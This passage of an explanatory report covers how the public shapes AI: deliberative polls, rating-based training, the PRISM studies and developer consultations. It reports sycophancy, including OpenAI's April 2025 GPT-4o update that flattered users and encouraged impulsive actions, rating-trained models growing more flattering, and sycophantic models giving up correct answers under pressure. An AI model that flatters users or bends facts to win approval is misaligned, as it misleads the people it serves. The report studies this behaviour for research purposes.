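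Reviewers sometimes have ties to the sponsors. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that helped vet the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents, had also advised the group of companies behind the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Other reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, and academics in India.

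The agenda, which the convener sets, is harder to balance than the briefing. The 2023 forum was about how chatbots should treat their users. The claims clerk from earlier sections could have given her view there on whether a chatbot should tell customers that it's a machine, but not on whether her employer should be allowed to require her to use one.

Company sponsorship makes this more worrying, since Meta clearly has much more interest in learning how to make its products acceptable than in asking whether it should build them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab works closely with industry in other ways too. In July 2026 it hosted an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and experts on the obstacles people face in adopting AI, according to its *Understanding AI Adoption*.

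Sponsorship didn't prevent inconvenient results. Meta sells AI glasses, and in the forum it organized with Stanford, support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%. A later section covers what companies did with such findings.

Researchers could measure how much the briefing matters by having critics of the sponsor write a second version and randomly assigning each version to half the groups. If both halves reached similar conclusions, readers could worry less about who wrote the briefing. The same experiment could also let half the groups choose some of the proposals.

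### Do groups go to extremes?

Discussion can make people's views more extreme, an effect the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization. People in a group that already leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side, and some exaggerate their views to fit in.

David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues.

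Fishkin replies that these groups lacked the main features of a deliberative poll. Their members mostly agreed from the start, had no balanced briefing or moderator, and had to try to reach a joint verdict. In a deliberative poll, organizers assign people to mixed groups at random and collect their answers privately.

The evidence from deliberative polls mostly supports Fishkin. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reanalyzed four American polls in *DeliberationBench*, including the 2023 chatbot forum. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. In the chatbot forum, American users and non-users also moved closer together. There were exceptions. In Germany, for example, people under 25 and older people moved further apart on humanlike and offensive chatbots.

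Group polarization, the tendency of discussion to exaggerate what people already think, also can't easily explain the change on past conversations. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the average rating for reusing them without telling the user started almost exactly in the middle of the scale and fell well below it. The cause is less clear for secretly humanlike chatbots. Participants in all four countries started out opposed and became more so, which could result from group polarization or from good arguments on that side. Looking at each small group separately would help distinguish these explanations, because polarization should make groups that began in favor more favorable.

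### A chatbot in place of the group

If reading arguments is enough to produce considered opinions, much of the expense of a deliberative poll is unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this, although their aim was to judge whether AI models influence people in acceptable ways. They had 4,088 Americans rate proposals from the four deliberative polls, talk to one of six AI models, and rate the proposals again. About half of the 65 proposals were about chatbots, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, voting and climate. Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to talk about the proposals and the rest about travel.

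The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that gained support after people discussed them with a model tended to be the ones that had gained support in the deliberative polls. This held for both the chatbot questions and the political ones. The pattern did not appear among people who talked about travel, so it didn't come simply from answering the questions twice or using a chatbot.

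This suggests that the direction of change in a deliberative poll depends a lot on information and arguments, which people can also get without a group. Discussion with other people may help narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which grew by a negligible 0.03 points after the conversations with AI models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than human opponents to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

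Agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't show that an AI model's influence is fair, because both could lean the same way. The people who write briefings and the companies that train models draw on many of the same experts and publications. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't choose briefing materials from a neutral standpoint. They also warn against training models to match deliberative polls, and note that a model could sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

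The chatbot forum is a noisy standard. Only four of the American changes in 2023 were significantly larger than the controls', so many of the smaller ones may be chance. Because random error weakens the measured match, models and deliberation may match more closely than the study found.

To separate the effects of reading and discussion, researchers could randomly assign people to read a briefing, to read it and talk to an AI model, to read it and discuss it with a mixed group, or to do none of these. If people who only read the briefing changed as much as those who discussed it in groups, the Maryland simulations would be better value, because the same money would pay for a much larger sample.

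### How long the answers stay good

Participants in the chatbot forum took their final survey after the event, while the arguments were still fresh. We don't know whether they kept their new opinions. Fishkin's team surveyed participants in the 2021 climate poll again a year later, and a year after an earlier American poll, it found effects on how participants intended to vote. Those are good signs that deliberation can have lasting effects, but people with long-standing party loyalties may remember a weekend on national politics better than one on chatbot settings.

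The results wouldn't necessarily be worthless if participants' changes of opinion faded. Someone who returns to their old opinion because they forgot the arguments hasn't found a reason to reject the new one. But if they change their mind after two more years of using chatbots, their later opinion may be better considered than the one they formed during the deliberation.

Public opinion before deliberation also changes over time. Before the forum on AI glasses in November 2025, 38.2% of the American participants saw AI's impact on their lives as positive, compared with 49.8% before the 2023 forum. After deliberating, 47.2% of the 2025 participants did. They were therefore slightly less positive after studying AI than a similar sample had been before studying it two years earlier. The drop in the starting figure between the forums was larger than the rise during either one, though the forums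 covered different products and the samples may have differed in other ways.

Proposals can also become outdated. Participants in the October 2025 poll studied Colorado's AI law before it took effect. Within months, a working group backed by the governor had agreed on a framework to replace it, as The Gazette reported. The participants' views on a company's duties toward the people it screens could still help legislators write the new law, but their opinions of the old provisions would be of little use.

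## Do people reward the AI answers they say they want?

Participants in the forums on chatbots described how they wanted AI to behave, but AI companies mostly learn this by having people rate a model's answers or choose between them. People tend to reward models that seem strong on the qualities they say they value, though they also reward length and flattery, which can make an answer seem better than it is.

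### How ratings train a chatbot

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers they prefer. A standard version assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If 60% of people prefer a longer answer to a shorter one, the longer answer's score must be about 0.4 higher. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. Unless something limits this adjustment, the chatbot will give the longer answer to almost everyone, including the 40% who preferred the shorter one.

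Ratings are a form of revealed preference, because the company infers what people want from their choices between actual answers. This has an advantage over asking them directly, since someone who can't describe a good explanation may still recognize one. But people often rate an answer without knowing whether it is true. The claims clerk from earlier sections can tell whether a letter reads well, but perhaps not whether the regulation it cites exists. She also rates the letter before she finds out how the customer reacts to it.

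### Seven priorities and 29,347 ratings

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains both stated preferences and ratings from the same people. Crowdworkers first rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) compares the stated importance of seven qualities with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people.

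On average, participants rated helpfulness (90) and factual accuracy (89) as the most important qualities in an answer, and reflecting their own values (54) as the least important. To see whether participants rewarded these qualities, Chen and colleagues first measured features that a computer can extract from the text, such as cautious phrases as a stand-in for safety. They also measured features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length. The table shows how much higher people rated an answer that was one standard deviation (a typical difference between answers) higher on a feature, when its other features were the same.

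| Feature of the answer | Quality it stood for in the survey | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 points |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.7 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Absence of writing defects | Well written and coherent | +1.6 |
| Cautious phrases | Safe | About 0 |

Features absent from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the stand-ins for all seven stated qualities. On average, people who considered a quality more important did not reward its stand-in noticeably more. From these results alone, a developer would conclude that stated preferences barely predict what people reward.

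But some of these stand-ins are poor. The computer measured how factual and informative an answer was by counting numbers and capitalized words, which has little to do with what people mean when they ask for facts. Chen and colleagues therefore also used participants' own judgments of how well their favorite answers did on each quality. They combined the judgments of half the participants into a profile of each of the 21 models, then checked whether the priorities of the other half matched these profiles.

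This time, people did tend to give higher ratings to models that others had found strong in the qualities they said they cared about, such as creativity. On average, a one-standard-deviation difference in both a person's priority and a model's profile had an effect of 0.85 points, compared with 0.00 for the text stand-ins in the same analysis. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, so it wasn't just due to good models pleasing everyone.

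The perception-based measure is the fairer test of whether people mean what they say, but it can't show that they get what they ask for. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who sincerely wants facts may be misled into rewarding length.

Concrete requests better predicted how much people rewarded length. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. If the estimate is taken literally, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length about six points less weight than someone who never did, enough to cancel the average preference for length. Asking users in settings how long answers should be would therefore probably be more useful than asking how much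 they value helpfulness.

The preference for length may not extend to today's chatbots. PRISM instructed the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57. People who prefer 80 words to 40 may not prefer 800 to 400. PRISM also didn't vary length at random, so the longer answers may have been better in ways the analysis missed.

### Half ask for the truth

The survey asked participants to describe in their own words how AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed all 1,500 responses in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no other value came up in more than about a quarter.

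But people meant different things by the truth. Some wanted a chatbot to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. A few wanted it to state unpopular facts and ignore political correctness. A chatbot can satisfy all of them on a settled question like the boiling point of water, but not on a contested one like immigration. Some other wishes conflicted directly. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. The responses averaged only 40 words, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

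Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Twelve included factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but it may happen because most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. A user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught the model making things up, while another, who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, considered the correct answers propaganda. So a user's preference is good evidence about accuracy only when the user knows the subject and is willing to be corrected.

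### The same people two years later

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when they reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their wishes. It's easy to agree with your own words, but when invited to edit them, fewer than half did, and most of the edits were small. These wishes seem to have been much more stable than opinions on data centers.

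Participants then talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. The researchers had trained a second version on everyone's ratings from 2023, and a third to adapt to each person's own ratings. A fourth received a written description of the person, which for some participants included a summary of their stated preferences. After seeing one answer from each, people chose as follows:

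| Model | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to the person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% |

Training on ratings clearly helped, but adapting to individuals added little. The description seems to have done harm, mostly by making answers shorter. Chen and colleagues still found lasting differences between people in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to measure any one person's preference well.

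Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them when they shouldn't have. An AI grader scored them half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and its scores for acting like a friend rose slightly more. Participants rewarded both traits, but they rewarded specific, relevant detail more.

Even within the experiment, a person's preferences depended on how the researchers measured them. People's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the best model only 69% of the time. Ratings agreed with behavior, such as which model people wrote to first, in 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. A company that optimized for attention could end up with a different chatbot from one that optimized for ratings.

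### Should an AI follow your choices or your instructions?

An AI agent acting for someone could learn what they want from their instructions or their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and could win money from its choices, which gave them a reason to write carefully. Later they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. For the 267 people in the analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these later choices from different sets of information.

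| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| An AI-written description based on their past choices | 73% |
| Their 13 past choices | 74% |

Predictions based on people's choices beat those based on their instructions by less than half a decision out of 13. But only two choices were needed to predict as well as the instructions did, as long as the pairs weren't too easy. The result for AI-written descriptions suggests that words can convey these preferences and that most people didn't find the right ones. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, the descriptions did no better than people's own instructions.

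Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, but people were poor judges of which worked better for them. When they had to pick one source for the agent to use, 56% of those for whom one worked better picked that one, which is not significantly better than chance.

Lotteries are a limited test of how AI should learn what people want. Each lottery came with its prizes and probabilities, but chatbot users aren't told how likely an answer is to be wrong. The new pairs of lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which favors learning from past choices.

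A deeper limitation is that Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose. That makes sense for lotteries, but if someone keeps choosing flattering answers and regretting it, an AI that learned from those choices could predict the next one perfectly and still serve that person badly. Ellis and Huang suggest that future research examine cases where what people say and what they choose may differ, for example because they give too much weight to the present.

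### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party to explain why online platforms can misread their users. When guests empty a bowl of potato chips, the host may refill it, even though some of them were hoping someone would take it away. Refilling an empty salad bowl, by contrast, would probably be welcome.

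In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side while it is still interested, and takes time that would otherwise be worth *W*. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item tempts the impulsive side into taking another one, whatever the reflective side wants. If the user visits at all, then

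average number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In both equations, the first part covers the items the user wanted on reflection, and the second covers those the user went on to consume anyway. The table shows some results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average items | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
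| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Use rises from five items to eight in both cases, so a company that measures only use can't tell whether it has made its users better or worse off. If it keeps making the content more tempting, use keeps rising until *p* passes 0.83. At that point the net benefit turns negative and users who anticipate this stop coming, so the company would see users suddenly leave after the changes that had seemed most successful. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make users happy, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed.

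They also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. That is an ethical judgment, and it can be wrong. Someone who plans never to eat dessert may be too strict with themselves.

Rating an answer takes more thought than scrolling to the next video, so ratings should be less impulsive than use. But people usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. In a two-week study in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers again about two days later. When their trust changed, it mostly fell, sometimes because they had checked the answer or seen the result of using it. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but a chatbot company could ask thousands of users to re-rate answers at little cost.

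Longer use can change ratings too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with AI that tried to build a relationship with users. In the first conversation, users found it 11 percentage points more engaging than AI that avoided doing so, but its appeal faded, and over the month they didn't find it more helpful. The paper concludes that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior in the long run.

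Waiting before asking people what they prefer is only a partial solution, because using an AI may create the preference that a company later measures. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

### Do people want flattery?

Several experiments have found that people reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

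In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people talk with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the one that challenged them were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

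In a separate survey by the same team, people said they valued emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. Yet many of those who chose between the three models picked the one that provided both. This gap between stated preferences and choices is clearer than any in PRISM, but it doesn't prove that the survey answers were insincere. People may have discovered that they liked something they hadn't expected to want from a machine.

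Sycophancy also seems to have a downside that a rating wouldn't capture. After three weeks of conversations about personal matters, users of the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that people may not reward extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. It first tested how well each version held up when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

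Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users 72–80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

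Naveed and Fain point out that these results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy test was separate from the discussions, and the policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, had no correct answer. Users may also have rated the objective version lower because of its tone. Testing a version that disagreed warmly would show whether users object to the disagreement itself or only to how the model expresses it.

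### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how user ratings can mislead a company that takes them at face value. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, but began withdrawing it within days.

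OpenAI concluded that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, since it can favor more agreeable answers. But the update also included other changes, including to the model's memory, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused it. The trial failed in the way Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict, because approval and use can rise whether a chatbot has become more useful or more flattering. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over bad behavior even if trial users like the model.

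When OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether that August, users protested until the company restored it. This doesn't necessarily mean they wanted flattery, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version and they were defending an earlier one, though The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that model too as known for pleasing people. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying subscribers said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed time to move creative work elsewhere. Others were angry at the company. In Wu's analysis of the campaign, 15.3% of the posts with a clear theme were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, slightly more than the 14.9% about people's experiences with the model.

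OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers could use it after OpenAI restored it. And even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

The figure also doesn't measure how much those users cared. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some built their own versions before the retirement. Building a replacement takes planning, which suggests that they wanted the model on reflection as well as on impulse. But people also plan ahead for habits they may wish they didn't have, as when smokers stock up before a price rise. It would be more revealing to ask former users a year later whether they still miss the model.

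## What have developers and governments done when the signals conflicted?

A public consultation is binding if the organizer must adopt the result, as with some referendums. It is advisory if decision-makers consider the result but can reject it, and only advertising if no result could have changed what they did. AI developers' public programs have informed a few decisions, but none has been binding. Governments have followed public opinion closely on data centers but much less on AI itself.

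### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to contribute 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

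Polis sorts people who vote alike into groups and favors statements that every group supports. It gives each statement a score by calculating the following for each group and multiplying the results:

(votes in favor + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

In large groups, this is nearly the same as multiplying together the share of each group in favor. With two groups of equal size, a rule supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other scores about 0.45, while a rule supported by 68% of each scores about 0.46. The second rule ranks higher although fewer people support it overall. This scoring protects minorities, but it also tends to remove divisive rules, including some on which a developer most needs guidance.

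Anthropic merged similar statements and used the resulting "constitution" to train a model. In this method, called constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the rules, then judges which of two answers fits the rules better. Those judgments replace many of the human ratings described in the previous section. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

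*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse.

Anthropic did not release the public's model as a product. But when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it credited the experiment with one new principle in Claude's constitution, which encouraged respect for disability rights. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) classes the experiment as consultative because participants give input but have no power over the final model. Participants did lack that power, but the new principle shows that their input had some effect.

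Anthropic's later projects reached far more people, including the 81,000 users and 51,993 Americans mentioned earlier. Participants answered questions about hopes, worries and policy, but did not vote on rules for training Claude.

### OpenAI compares its rulebook with the public's views

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. One team let people spread voting tokens across several statements, which recorded how strongly people supported a statement as well as how many did. Another produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported.

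The teams also ran into problems. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved. A company that consults only people recruited online will therefore tend to get favorable opinions of its models.

OpenAI then formed a team to bring public input into its models. In August 2025 it published a comparison between public views and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process:

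1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects.
2. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec.
4. Researchers and AI models looked for disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI staff decided which changes to adopt.

The participants agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time, but this is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, random rankings would have matched the participants' half the time. The model had also learned from human preferences earlier in training, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. It would help to know how often participants agreed with each other.

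Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. One adopted change, quoted in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), clarified that models may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, as long as it isn't manipulative. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

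OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit this consultation with several improvements in the September 2025 version of the Spec, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. OpenAI also noted that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the firmest rules.

### Erotica for adults

A large share of the 2025 participants wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already planned to allow this eventually but postponed it, saying the safeguards needed more work. In October, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. After heavy public criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

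OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotica feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that investors were alarmed after Grok, a rival chatbot, produced illegal sexual images of children. OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was also wrong more than 10% of the time. Axios describes demand for AI erotica as booming, so OpenAI passed up a commercial opportunity as well as going against its own survey.

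OpenAI had good reason not to treat the survey as decisive, because participants had judged erotic answers without weighing children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent. Asking a different question can also give a different impression of public opinion. Most participants in Meta's 2023 forum wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, but someone can hold that view and still think adults should be free to ask for an erotic story.

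### Product data and the 2026 rulebook

OpenAI acts much faster on what it learns from users. In January 2026 it shortened the default thinking time of one of its models because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It made another small cut in early February.

| What people wanted | Main signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Faster answers | User behavior | Shortened thinking time |
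| The return of GPT-4o | Complaints | Restored it, then retired it, citing low use |
| Political content for broad audiences | Survey | Clarified that models may write it |
| Political content tailored to individuals | Survey | Refused |
| Erotica for adults | Survey | Announced it, then shelved it |

Users' behavior and complaints concerned the product they were using, and OpenAI could respond by changing a setting or restoring a model. The survey proposals could also affect people outside the conversation, such as voters or children, which is a reason for more caution. But they were also riskier for OpenAI, and the public can't easily tell which concern OpenAI acted on.

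OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes to the Spec, but that people inside the company approve the final text. It also gives some signals from users more authority than others. A model can infer a user's preferred tone from context, but it can depart from objectivity only if the user explicitly asks, and no request can override the hard safety rules.

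On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI will keep learning from research, use and feedback, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the new version. Neither article mentions a survey or forum as a basis for the revision.

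Asking the public after publication limits what they can influence. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that people tend to experience participation as tokenistic when it starts after the goals are fixed. OpenAI, for example, could have surveyed people before it removed sections of its Model Spec telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, though he found the new Spec similar to the old one overall.

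The new Spec applies an idea from deliberation to individual users. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it tells the model to consider how a user might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. But the model must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. This resembles the difference between using a deliberative poll to advise a council and using one to replace an election.

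### When a product matches a forum's result

Meta convened its forums to inform its products, but it is hard to tell from the products alone whether the forums influenced them. For example, Meta later gave its chatbot a memory and let users delete what it stores, which fits what participants in the 2023 forum came to prefer. But ChatGPT had offered similar controls since early 2024, so Meta may have been copying a competitor or following ordinary privacy practice.

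Meta could provide better evidence by publishing its plan for a feature before a forum, then listing which parts it changed afterward and which recommendations it rejected. OpenAI came closer to this in 2025, because readers could compare its written Spec with the public's answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project asks people in dozens of countries recurring questions about AI through its Global Dialogues. The dialogues have an advantage over Meta's forums because they are independent of any one company's product plans. But they can only inform developers, who are free to ignore the results.

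*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic governance of AI alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. Public input contributed to Claude's disability principle and the changes to OpenAI's Spec, but the companies chose the questions and kept the final decision, so these cases don't contradict that conclusion.

### Colorado passes a law and replaces it

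Colorado's AI Act was the first broad state law in the United States on AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required companies that build or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, but said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

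Technology companies and other businesses pressed for changes to Colorado's law, while consumer and labor groups defended it. In August 2025, talks broke down over who should be liable when a system discriminates, and the legislature postponed the law until the end of June 2026. Most Americans in the University of Maryland survey that summer wanted the government to test such systems, a requirement that in some ways goes further than the law.

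Colorado's law also came under federal pressure in December 2025, when President Trump issued an order that criticized it and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, requires companies to tell people when AI is involved in important decisions and lets them seek human review of unfavorable ones. It drops the old law's general duty to prevent discrimination.

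Business pressure largely prevailed, but the provisions that survived are close to what people in surveys and forums most often ask for, to be informed and to have a human involved. Legislators got little guidance from polls on the disputed point of whether the software company or the employer should pay when a test misses something, because a person can want AI tested and have no opinion on who should pay.

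California did something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although the polls favored it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but leaves out the audits SB 1047 would have required. In both states, supporters of regulation got a law that industry had helped narrow.

### Officials and data centers

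Local officials have been much more responsive to opposition to data centers. Governments in hundreds of counties had restricted data centers even before the November votes. Most of those votes were binding, unlike hearings and petitions, which can only inform officials.

Even a clear local refusal may not stop a project. In August 2025, after residents crowded into meetings to oppose a large data center called Project Blue, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site. Annexation would have given the data center city water. The developer pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design cooled by air instead of water. Residents had changed how the data center would use water, one of their main concerns, but the council couldn't keep it out of the region.

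States have mostly regulated the effects of data centers without stopping construction. In 2025, Oregon required a separate class of electricity customer for data centers so that households would not pay the data centers' share of grid costs. Texas made large new users of electricity accept power cuts in an emergency. This approach matched public opinion in Navigator's December 2025 poll, but opinion has since hardened against data centers, and some legislators have gone further.

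In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have supported a pause that exempted a project in the town of Jay, where a paper mill had closed. Mills said the project had strong local support. She sided with opinion in one town over the decision of the state's elected legislature. Her reason would have justified an exemption for Jay, but the veto blocked the pause in every other town too.

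### Eleven thousand answers on copyright

In December 2024, the British government asked the public how copyright law should treat AI training. It preferred to let companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. It received more than 11,500 responses by the end of February 2025. By the government's count, 88% of those who answered through its online form wanted AI companies to be required to get a license in every case, and 3% chose its preferred option.

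The count is a poor estimate of British opinion. The ratio of 88 to 3 is about 29 to one, so by the equation used earlier for public hearings, the public could have been evenly divided if people who wanted licenses were 29 times as likely to respond. That is quite possible, because only about one adult in 5,000 responded, and organizations urged writers, musicians and photographers to take part.

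Like comments at a hearing, the responses were more useful as evidence of practical problems. For instance, a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's websites can't easily opt out on each one.

Musicians also released a silent album in protest, newspapers campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted for stronger protection. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Creators had stopped the proposal but not won the licensing rule that most respondents wanted. The consultation informed the decision, but it is impossible to say how much the count of responses mattered because the government was also under this other pressure.

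### Why Congress passed so little

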